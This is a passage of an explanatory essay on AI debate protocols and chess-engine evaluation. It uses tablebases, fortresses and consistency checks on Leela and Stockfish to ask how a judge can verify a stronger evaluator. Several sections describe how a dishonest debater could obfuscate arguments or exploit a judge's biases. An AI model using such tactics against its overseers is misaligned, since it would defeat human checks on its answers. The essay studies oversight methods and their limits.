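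According to the same post, the difficulty arises where no such procedure exists. A system may have learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of data, and a person could check the reasoning behind a shortcut only in a much longer form, perhaps too long for the system to write out. The debaters can then break a question into parts that neither of them can answer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions they have enough computing power to verify. Playouts have a similar limit, since they test a claim only as well as the players can play.

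### Prover-estimator debate

Most questions have no final score to settle them, so researchers have looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without finding the flaw in the opponent's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-sum game in which the two debaters have different tasks. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is.

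1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which on average is larger the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims, with a rule for working out the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
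3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together they imply a probability for the current claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for higher stakes.
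5. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim directly. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer and whether she predicted the direction.

Suppose a claim is true, Bob gives it a probability of 0.3, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8, Alice gains 0.5 times the stake. Bob can avoid this loss by making those probabilities too low as well, but Alice then picks the subclaim where his probability is furthest off. Eventually Bob has to give inconsistent probabilities or contradict the judge. The stakes rise from round to round so that Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

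Suppose the claim is false because exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90% but adds that they can't all be true, which is consistent with a probability of zero for the claim itself. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error is at most 0.01. Bob can therefore limit Alice's gains by being suitably uncertain, whereas under the older rules the honest debater would have had to find the false subclaim.

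Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob can give probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. He needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice to produce them. The proof shows that such a Bob exists but not how to build one in practice, because the construction uses the true answers. The computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

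### The stability condition

An honest Alice can run into trouble if very small errors in the subclaims can overturn the claim. Bob could then be completely wrong about the claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would gain very little by picking any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. It is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if the following holds for every ε:

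if the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

A low ρ means that the argument tolerates errors well. Suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. The majority is overturned if one sixth of all the studies change sides, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If a random quarter of the supporting studies were wrong, each would be wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority would certainly be overturned, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error among the 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. For a proof in which all *q* steps must be correct, ρ is *q*.

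The reward for honesty also depends on ρ. In a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1/4,096, a weak signal to learn from. Alice may lose if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, but false claims don't become easier to defend, because the guarantee against dishonest arguments doesn't depend on stability.

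### How much the protocol settles

The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version of July 2026 uses the definition above.

Beth Barnes, who led the earlier experiments with human debaters, raised a broader doubt in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She admired the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's opinion of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look just like them, and Barnes didn't think the protocol does this for the 2020 examples. Irving agreed that the problem remains. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that a claim has a stable argument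 if enough independent evidence supports it, but they don't know how many questions are like this in practice. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have been able to make more stable arguments by relying more on independent evidence.

In the same discussion, a commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the method works only if Bob knows what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of one model, and that it would fail against a stronger Alice. Charlie Steiner asked about judges who always find certain kinds of claim too plausible. Alice could steer the debate towards such claims, and Bob would lose whether he disagreed with the judge or was inconsistent. Irving conceded that systematic human bias is a big issue and that the protocol does not remove it.

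*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, simpler protocol. Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support her claim but at most half do, she misrepresents at least a quarter of the studies she cites, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these. Over *d* rounds the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and repeating the debate somewhat more than ρ<sup>*d*</sup> times makes catching it very likely. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better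 if it relies only on human judgments, without information about how people reach them, so better rules alone will not remove the need for stable arguments.

### Stability in sharp chess positions

None of this work applies the stability condition to chess, so the following is an inference from its definition. Suppose Alice claims that White wins after a certain move. The natural subclaims are that White still wins after each of Black's legal replies, and all of them must be true. ρ is then the number of replies, which might be 30 in an ordinary position or 2 if the move is a check. Over five such rounds, ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is 30<sup>5</sup> = 24.3 million with 30 replies each time and 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 with two. A complete proof has the same number of final positions, so the debate saves no work over checking the proof in full. Even with only two replies each time, a line of forty moves would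 require more than a trillion debates.

To do better, Alice would need an argument that rests on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. She might say that White has more space, a safer king and better-placed pieces. This could be reasonable in a quiet position, but it fails in a sharp one, where a single move can change the result. When Kasparov resigned in game 2, nearly all the general evidence favoured White, but it would not matter if 45...Qe3 draws. Counting White's advantages may tolerate errors well and still give the wrong answer, while going through Black's replies gives the right answer but depends on judging every one correctly. If ρ has to be small, Alice may lose the debate even when her evaluation of a sharp position is correct, although two strong engines could play the position out in an afternoon.

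Playouts can serve as the evidence in a stable argument. If White wins two thirds of a large number of decisive games, the claim that White wins most of them has a ρ of 4, as in the example with the drug studies. But this claim is only about games between these engines, so it would remain stable and true even if both engines had missed the same drawing move in every game.

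## Comparing evaluations with known results: endgame tablebases and fortresses

Computers have worked out the true value of every chess position with few enough pieces. An endgame tablebase is a database of these values, so a judge can look up a position instead of relying on the skill of two players. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that engines play strong moves in any position but usually without a guarantee, while tablebases play perfectly by lookup in the small part of chess they cover. Anyone can check an engine's evaluations of those positions against their true values.

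### How a tablebase works

A computer builds a tablebase backwards from the end of the game:

1. It lists every legal position with certain pieces, such as king and queen against king, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost in 0 for the player to move.
3. It marks every position from which a player can give checkmate at once as won in 1 half-move.
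4. It marks a position as lost in 2 if every legal move leads to a position that the opponent wins in 1.
5. It continues in this way, one half-move further from checkmate each time, until it finds no new wins or losses. All the remaining positions are draws.

Captures and pawn promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the computer needs the tablebases for those pieces first.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, and Black has only a king on c8. White plays Kc6. Black's king can go to b8 or d8, and White's queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. The first position is therefore won in 3 half-moves, and the position after Kc6 is lost in 2. To check the entry for the position after Kc6, a judge only has to look up the positions after Black's two legal moves and see that both are won in 1.

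Those two entries might also be wrong, but every win or loss depends on entries closer to checkmate, and the judge can recognise a checkmate. If a tablebase wrongly gives a position as won in 45 half-moves, a debater who knows the truth can point to a wrong entry with a shorter distance, then to another, and reach a visible error in at most 45 steps. This method works only if the entries include distances. If they gave only results, a group of positions could all count as wins because each leads to another in the group, although White never gets closer to checkmate.

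Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for all positions with up to seven pieces in 2018, according to revoof's post on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The seven-piece part covers about 424 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes. Since 2025, Lichess has also offered a partial eight-piece tablebase. It contains only about 1.3% of the possible positions, but Lichess estimates that these include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

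A tablebase is thus a complete argument for every result it contains, including wins that take more than 500 moves, and a judge can check any part of it. But a player who looks up a position learns the result, the distance and the best moves, but not why those moves are best.

### Two endings that experts misjudged

In 1851, Kling and Horwitz published a position in which a knight and king near a corner hold out against two bishops. For more than a century, players thought a defender who reached this position could draw. As late as 1981, Jonathan Speelman called it "probably a draw" in a book on endgames.

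Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle, settled the question in 1983 with a tablebase showing that two bishops generally beat a knight. The win can take up to 66 moves, and it takes 45 from the Kling and Horwitz position (NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*). The longest wins are still draws in practice because of the fifty-move rule.

The experts had believed the ending was a draw because nobody could find a win, and a playout provides the same kind of evidence. One player did win it in 1975, and recalls in The Spectator's *Brace of bishops* having no idea of the correct strategy and simply trying to crowd the king and knight into a corner. Players have since drawn a rough plan from the tablebase. The bishops first force Black out of the corner, which takes several moves, and then prevent the same defence in another corner. The plan helps a person follow the win but does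 not prove the win. Thompson's computations also overturned the view, held since 1634 according to Stiller, that queen against two bishops is generally a draw.

Players knew that a queen beats a rook in the endgame but underestimated how hard it was to win. Thompson had built a tablebase for this ending to settle a dispute with David Levy, an International Master, about whether such databases were feasible. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how top players at a tournament in New Jersey called the win "quite easy" and then repeatedly failed against the computer's perfect defence.

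In 1977, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win a queen against rook ending from a position in which perfect play captures the rook in 31 moves. He failed to capture it within 50. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the 50th move. A judge who used Browne's first attempt as a playout would have seen a draw in a position that was certainly won.

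### Testing engines against perfect play

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on three- and four-piece endings. They used every position in which the player to move could worsen the result. They counted a move as an error if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win still counted as correct.

They compared a strong network with a weak one that had barely begun its training. Each network first played without search, choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability, and then with a search of 400 nodes. In the four-piece endings, the strong network made the following numbers of errors:

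| Ending | Positions | Errors without search | Errors with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 |

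The strong network was wrong in about one in 430 positions without search and about one in 29,000 with it. The weak network was wrong in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with it. In three-piece positions, the strong network made five errors without search and none with it.

These averages hide higher error rates on rare kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the queen against rook positions are draws, and the strong network got 2% of those wrong without search, about eight times its error rate for the ending as a whole. It also made more errors on positions whose distance from checkmate was uncommon. One would expect this of judgment learned from examples, but Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase and did not check how often each kind had come up in training.

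Search corrected all errors whose consequences came soon, but it sometimes made the choice of move worse. In one position, the network slightly preferred a winning pawn move, giving it a probability of 35.6% against 34.8% for a king move that only draws. But it evaluated the position after the king move more highly, and since the search relies on these evaluations, Leela chose the king move until it had searched more than 2,000 nodes. In another position, the network evaluated a drawing move at 0.91, close to a certain win, and Leela needed to search about 12,000 nodes to find a winning move. A judge who saw only the initial evaluation of 0.91 would have had no reason to doubt it.

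Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, repeated the test with newer versions of both engines and added a 1% sample of some five-piece endings. Without search, Leela's network chose a wrong move in 1.3% of won positions and 1.1% of drawn ones, compared with 1.5% and 1.7% for Stockfish. The researchers had set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength, so these rates are weak evidence about which engine is better. Searching 400 nodes greatly reduced both engines' errors in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it.

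Leela's error rate in this test rises from 0.1% with three pieces to 0.9% with four and 1.7% with five. The endings differ in more than the number of pieces, so one can't extend this trend to a full board, but there is no reason here to expect error rates to stay low. Some errors are also hard to understand. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors came in positions where White was attacking the pawn. People usually find these positions easy because they can often take the pawn.

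Both tests measure the quality of the engines' moves. An engine can choose a correct move and still give the position a completely wrong evaluation, as happens in fortresses.

### Penrose's position

In a fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break, however many extra pieces it has. The mathematician Roger Penrose composed an extreme example, which the Penrose Institute published in 2017 as a puzzle that people could solve and computers could not. White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns.

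ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that the engine Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, while Houdini 5 gave 24.91 after searching 34 half-moves deep. The position is nevertheless a draw, for reasons that take only a few sentences:

- Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns block one another, so only the bishops can move.
- All three bishops move on dark squares, while all of White's pawns stand on light squares. The bishops can therefore never capture a pawn.
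- White moves the king from one light square to another, where no bishop can attack it. White must not capture a rook or advance the pawn on c6, because that would free Black's pieces.

Black can make no progress, and after fifty moves the game is a draw. A novice with a board can check each of these claims. Together they give White a reply to every Black move, so they prove the draw. Tsvetkov guessed that a proof for Kasparov's final position in game 2 would take about 100 billion lines, but this proof needs only one rule for moving the king. A debater who knew this argument could show in a minute that an evaluation of 31.72 pawns is wrong.

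The engines' error comes partly from counting pieces and partly from searching bishop moves that lead nowhere. When ChessBase removed two of the bishops, Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds, but with only one removed, it did not find it in a reasonable time. Frederic Friedel, who wrote the article, pointed out that an engine playing White would keep the draw anyway, because it would have no reason to make the losing moves. He had not tested this on older engines, which might capture a rook instead.

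Friedel found another position more revealing. White, already far behind in material, has to give up a bishop and then close the position with a series of pawn moves. Engines reject the sacrifice and lose.

### Fortresses that are not fortresses

People can also be wrong about fortresses. *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017) presents a study by Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who had worked with the Deep Blue team, in which White gives up a rook for a knight and then closes the position. Illescas thought his first version, composed in 2006, was a draw until he found that Black could decline the rook and get his own rook behind White's pawns. He had to change the position to make the fortress hold.

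Illescas also suggested that engines could recognise a fortress by checking whether several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation and whether it stays stable. If so, there is no win. Readers of the article replied with a 1981 study by Paul Lamford, in which White seems unable to get through, as in a fortress, but can win. In one reader's analysis, White rearranges the rooks and then sacrifices the queen to open a path. That reader thought Illescas's test would fail here.

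Another reader, JoshuaVGreen, observed that a person would probably call both Illescas's and Lamford's positions draws, while an engine would evaluate both as wins, so each would be right about one position. He also suspected that real fortresses are much rarer than positions that only look like one. If so, an engine that favors the side with extra pieces will usually be right. A judge should therefore ask whether an argument for a fortress covers every move, including sacrifices, as the argument for Penrose's position does, and not accept "I can't see a way through" as proof.

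### A team of AlphaZero players

Different players might have different blind spots. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested this by training one AlphaZero network to act as a team of ten players. They rewarded nine of the players both for winning and for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. The tenth, player 0, only tried to win. In total, the team played as many training games as the single AlphaZero the researchers compared it with.

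The researchers collected 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them, and other fortresses and blocked positions. Most have too many pieces for a tablebase, so their known results depend on arguments like the one above. An engine passed if its evaluation after searching was within 0.25 of the correct value, on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. The AlphaZero players examined one million lines in the short search and 100 million in the long search. The other engines had two minutes for the short search and 20 minutes for the long one.

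| Engine | Short search | Long search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Player 0 alone | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Team, player chosen by a rule | 41.5% | 49.7% |
| Team, at least one player right | 43.4% | 54.7% |

Crystal, a version of Stockfish, misjudged about four positions in ten despite having special code for detecting fortresses. Stockfish has since advanced from version 15 to 19 and may now do better.

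After the long search, at least one member of the team was right in 54.7% of the positions, compared with 45.3% for AlphaZero. But counting a position as solved when any member is right requires already knowing the answer. Zahavy and colleagues tried a rule that chose among the players with the highest evaluations, and it did no better than player 0 alone. In other types of puzzle and in games, choosing among the players helped more, and the team was about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. On fortresses, the evaluations did not reliably show which player was right.

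The test includes near-copies of Penrose's positions in which a small change turns the draw into a win or loss. In one, White has a checkmate in five moves, but a web version of Stockfish, not at full strength, evaluated the position as winning for Black. A high score on positions with known results is only impressive if a simple rule could not have produced it. Of the 29 variations on Penrose's positions, 23 are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would get 79% of them right without understanding any, a higher score than any engine reached on the full set.

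### From known results to unknown ones

Suppose a judge checks 300 random positions against a tablebase and the engine gets all of them right. If its error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

so the judge can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. This only holds for positions like those in the sample, however. A tablebase position has at most seven pieces, while people usually argue about positions with twenty or thirty. Nobody can draw a random sample of middlegame positions with known values.

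Zahavy and colleagues measured how well accuracy on one kind of position carries over to another. A smaller version of AlphaZero, trained normally, got 3.6% of the 53 positions right. When the researchers let it start half of its training games from the puzzles, without giving it the answers, it got 96.2% right, so such a network can learn fortresses.

They then trained the program on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17. With a random split, it got 88% of the test positions right. But when they kept the best-known Penrose position and all its variations out of the training, it got only 12% of those right, or 2 out of 17. Training on other fortresses, including Penrose's second one, hardly helped. A judge who tested the program only on the kinds of positions it had trained on would have seen excellent results and no warning of this failure.

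Barnes and Christiano hoped to find grounds for trusting what a system has learned without checking every case. Known results can provide such grounds for similar cases, but the judge would need to know which cases the engine treats as similar, and its evaluations don't reveal this. A chess player can easily see that Penrose's two positions contain the same idea, but the network apparently treated them as different problems.

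Failing a test against known results is more conclusive than passing one. If an engine confidently evaluates even one drawn position as a win, its confidence does not guarantee that it is right, however accurate it is on average. Disputed middlegame positions have no known results, so a judge needs another way to find errors. Fluri and colleagues did this by comparing Leela's evaluations with one another.

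## Testing whether an engine agrees with itself

The rules of chess guarantee that certain pairs of positions have the same true value, even when nobody knows what that value is. If an engine evaluates two such positions differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. A judge who knows the rules can detect such an error with any number of pieces on the board, whereas the complete tablebases cover only positions with seven or fewer.

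Fluri and colleagues state this as a general rule. Let *f* be a model that answers questions *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, which have true answers that nobody knows. Suppose people can verify that the questions stand in some relation *P*, and that the true answers must then stand in a relation *Q*. A consistent model satisfies

*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), …)

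Suppose a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. One of the forecasts must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

The size of a contradiction does put a lower limit on the error. If two positions have the same correct evaluation *v* and the engine's evaluations of them differ by *D*, then

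|*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) − *v*| + |*f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) − *v*| ≥ *D*

so at least one of them is off by *D*/2 or more. An engine that gives 0.6 for one position and −0.2 for its equivalent has made an error of at least 0.4 somewhere.

### Four checks for chess

Fluri and colleagues derived four checks from the rules of the game:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it changes nothing, so the evaluation should be the same before and after.
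- If a player makes the move the engine recommends, the evaluation should also stay about the same.
- If White and Black exchange their set-ups and the other player is now to move, that player has the same prospects as the first one had.
- If there are no pawns and neither king can castle, all directions on the board are alike. One can rotate the board in three ways or reflect it in four, and the evaluation should not change.

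Leela always evaluates from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the sign has to change after each move. If it gives −0.20 to a player who has only one legal reply to a check, it should give the opponent +0.20 after that reply.

The recommended-move check is less strict than the others. It treats the evaluation as a forecast of the result under best play, and uncertainty about that result shrinks as the game goes on. Some change is therefore legitimate, on the order of 1/*N* when the game has *N* half-moves left, or 0.025 for 40 half-moves. The researchers don't count such small changes as failures. A large change is harder to justify, because there is no new information and the search has only started one half-move later.

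### How often Leela contradicted itself

In the main experiment, Leela examined 400 nodes per position, with settings that removed nearly all random variation. Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the fourth check, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random boards on which both sides had the same four pieces. The table shows how often Leela's evaluations differed by more than a given amount on its scale from −1 to 1.

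| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. It occurred after about 120 recommended moves and on about 180 of the pawnless boards. The researchers recorded the largest difference among several versions of each pawnless board, so the test in the first row had more chances to produce a failure than the other three.

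In one failure, from a master game, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Anyone can follow White's mating attack and see that the first evaluation was wrong. In other examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. A judge can't tell from that difference alone which of the two estimates is closer to the truth.

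### Searching longer and searching for failures

The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. With a single node, which leaves little more than the network's intuition, 3.2% of the differences exceeded 0.5. That is about a hundred times the rate at 400 nodes, so most of Leela's consistency comes from search rather than intuition.

The gains were slower beyond 400 nodes, where searching eight times as many nodes made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the difference. The results lie almost on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each doubling of the search removes about the same share of the remaining failures. If this continued, making failures a hundred times rarer would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as many nodes.

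Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates from the best ones found so far. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. It then combined high-scoring boards by exchanging pieces between them, made small random changes, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting over. Each run examined 50,000 boards.

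With Leela at 1,600 nodes, random sampling found differences above 0.5 on about 25 boards, or 0.05% of them. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them on 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% of boards. The researchers summarise this as up to nine times as many failures, although their second genetic run found about twenty times as many differences above 0.75. The genetic runs found fewer small differences than random sampling did, but more of the severe failures that matter most to someone who wants to discredit an evaluation.

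The failure rate in a random sample is thus a poor guide to how many failures an opponent could find. A judge who hears that Leela contradicts itself after 0.03% of its recommended moves might reasonably trust it on a position that came up by chance, but that rate doesn't apply to a position chosen by an opponent.

### Stockfish and the problem of scales

Fluri and colleagues ran the same tests on Stockfish 15.1, using its neural network and a search of 81,000 nodes, which made it about as strong as Leela. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 after 1.1% of recommended moves and 0.8% of forced moves, in 0.9% of mirrored positions, and on 1.8% of the pawnless boards. Each of these rates is at least 20 times Leela's, but the researchers warn against comparing them directly.

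The researchers had to convert Stockfish's centipawns to Leela's scale using win, draw and loss probabilities. Since Stockfish can reach the ends of that scale without a forced checkmate, two of its evaluations can be further apart than two equally confident evaluations by Leela. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to this and take it as evidence that Stockfish's probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the predicted results occur.

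Comparing Stockfish with itself is safer. With the older, handwritten evaluation and 4.1 million nodes, it played about as well as the version with the neural network but contradicted itself much less, with differences above 0.5 in only 0.2% to 0.4% of cases, so equal playing strength does not guarantee equal consistency. The older evaluation might have been more consistent in itself, or the longer search might have corrected its inconsistencies. To find out, the researchers ran it again with 81,000 nodes. It then failed about as often as the neural network version or more, and much more often on the pawnless boards. They call this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

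### Was Leela superhuman at these settings?

A chess player objected online that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so little search. The player thought it was about as strong as a human expert at one node, and perhaps not superhuman even at 1,600. When the player ran a similar version of Leela at home on one of the study's mirrored examples, it found a winning rook move on both boards after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The player thought it odd that the researchers had spent days of computing time on the whole study but not a few seconds on each position. At three seconds each, however, 400,000 positions would take two weeks. Another concern was the use of random pawnless boards, which hardly ever arise in the games Leela learned from.

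The researchers replied that an outside test had estimated a 2021 version of Leela's rating on the human scale at roughly 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. No human player has reached 2900. They added that Leela's contributors thought newer versions were probably superhuman at 20 nodes, and that only one of the four checks used random boards. After talking privately with one of the researchers, the player accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman at several hundred nodes, though probably not at one node.

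This settles the dispute about playing strength, but the player's experiment still matters to anyone judging a particular evaluation. A contradiction at 400 nodes may disappear at 12,000, and a debater could fairly ask for the longer search before conceding. Even if it does disappear, it shows how far one could trust the first evaluation when the engine gave it.

### Contradictions that come from the search

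Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, and use it when nobody knows what a program's correct output should be. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested Stockfish 15 this way on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations from every expected relation between evaluations that they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the result. But they questioned what it meant, because Stockfish had searched only ten half-moves deep and many of the positions were random arrangements or chess problems. All four strong players they interviewed said a depth of ten was not enough for any purpose.

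The researchers next tried 21,000 positions from real games at a depth of 20. For one of the symmetries, the evaluations disagreed in 3.4% of cases on average across the tolerances they tried, and in almost none once they allowed a difference of more than 0.30. On the original mixture of positions, searching deeper did not reduce the disagreement, and evaluations of mirrored positions disagreed even more often. But when the researchers gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes for each of 200 realistic positions, the disagreement always disappeared beyond some depth.

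Whether the test finds a contradiction can depend on the search depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish's evaluation at depth 20 was +0.66, but its evaluation of the mirrored position was −2.17 instead of −0.66. The two evaluations were consistent at every depth from 12 to 19 and again from 25 onwards, so a check only at depth 19 would have missed this serious contradiction.

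Martin and colleagues traced most of these differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Once Stockfish has found a good move, it skips branches that cannot improve on that move, so the order affects which branches it examines. Turning the board round changes the order. When the researchers made Stockfish list the moves in matching order on both boards, the difference disappeared at a depth of ten in 95% of the random positions that had shown one, and in 64% of those from real games. At a depth of 20, it disappeared in only about 10% of the random positions and 5% of those from real games, though around half of all differences shrank to less than 0.4. In the most extreme cases, Stockfish had found a checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

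They conclude that this is "a feature, not a bug", since some order is unavoidable and making the order symmetrical would slow Stockfish down without improving its play. This is a good answer for a developer looking for faults to repair, but it is less reassuring to a judge, because an evaluation that depends on the order of a list of moves is uncertain by at least the difference that the order makes.

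If matching the order of moves makes the two results identical, Stockfish's neural network presumably gave matching evaluations on both boards. In that case, most of the contradictions at a depth of ten came from the search, the part of the engine that works step by step, and are weak evidence about the network's intuition, the judgment it learned from examples.

### Symmetries that programmers build in

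Leela did far better on mirrored positions than on any other check, but this is not good evidence that its network had learned to treat White and Black alike, because the program may turn the board round before the network evaluates it. Balaz (2020) asked about this on Leela's forum, in *Input planes for neural network*, and another user replied that the networks always receive the position from White's side, with the sides switched when Black is to move.

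According to the code of lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, the classical input format consists of 112 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Some grids show where each type of piece stands, starting with the pieces of the player to move. If Black is to move, the program flips the board so that Black's side is at the bottom. A position and its mirror image therefore produce almost the same input. The main exception is one grid that contains only zeros when White is to move and only ones when Black is.

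If the network in the 2023 study used this format, it could hardly have failed the mirror check badly, because it was evaluating almost the same input twice. The rotated and reflected boards are a better test because nothing in this format makes their inputs alike. Stockfish's programmers built in a similar symmetry. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish's early networks used the same numbers for set-ups that differ only in colour, although they rotated the board where chess would require a flip. The rotation was left over from shogi, the Japanese game for which the design was invented.

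A programmer could make an engine pass the remaining board checks just as easily, by having it turn every pawnless position to one standard orientation before evaluating it. All eight versions would then get the same evaluation, which could be as wrong as before. A judge therefore has to know how an engine was built before giving it credit for passing a check.

### An engine can be consistently wrong

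An engine that evaluated every position as exactly equal would pass all four checks. Real engines can also be wrong in ways these checks miss. Fritz 13 put Black almost 32 pawns ahead in Penrose's drawn fortress, and it would presumably have put White as far ahead in the mirrored position. The recommended-move check would probably have missed Deep Blue's mistake in the second game against Kasparov too, because the error lay in 45...Qe3, a move the engine did not recommend.

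The recommended-move check can also miss a lead that disappears gradually, because each drop in the evaluation is small enough to pass. A judge can catch this by letting the engine play many of its own recommended moves and comparing the first evaluation with the last, but a check that long is a playout.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how common consistent errors are in language models, using finance questions with known answers. They varied each question in ten ways and scored the consistency of the answers on a scale up to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the answers were all the same. Any test based on agreement would therefore have missed nearly half of the errors (0.60 × 0.777 ≈ 0.47). The proportion in chess could be quite different, and nobody could measure it for most positions,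 because their true values are unknown.

Consistency can still help to compare evaluators. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on chess positions and transformed versions of them. On pawnless boards rotated by 180 degrees, even the best model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often labelled the rotated positions illegal. On four other tests, which included mirrored boards and positions described in words, the more consistent models were also the more accurate, except that the top two were in reverse order. But six models are a small sample, and all of them evaluated positions poorly. The most accurate differed from Stockfish by 3.3 pawns on average. Stockfish was not perfectly consistent either, so the researchers had to discard rotated and mirrored pairs on which its evaluations disagreed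 too much.

### Consistency checks as cross-examination

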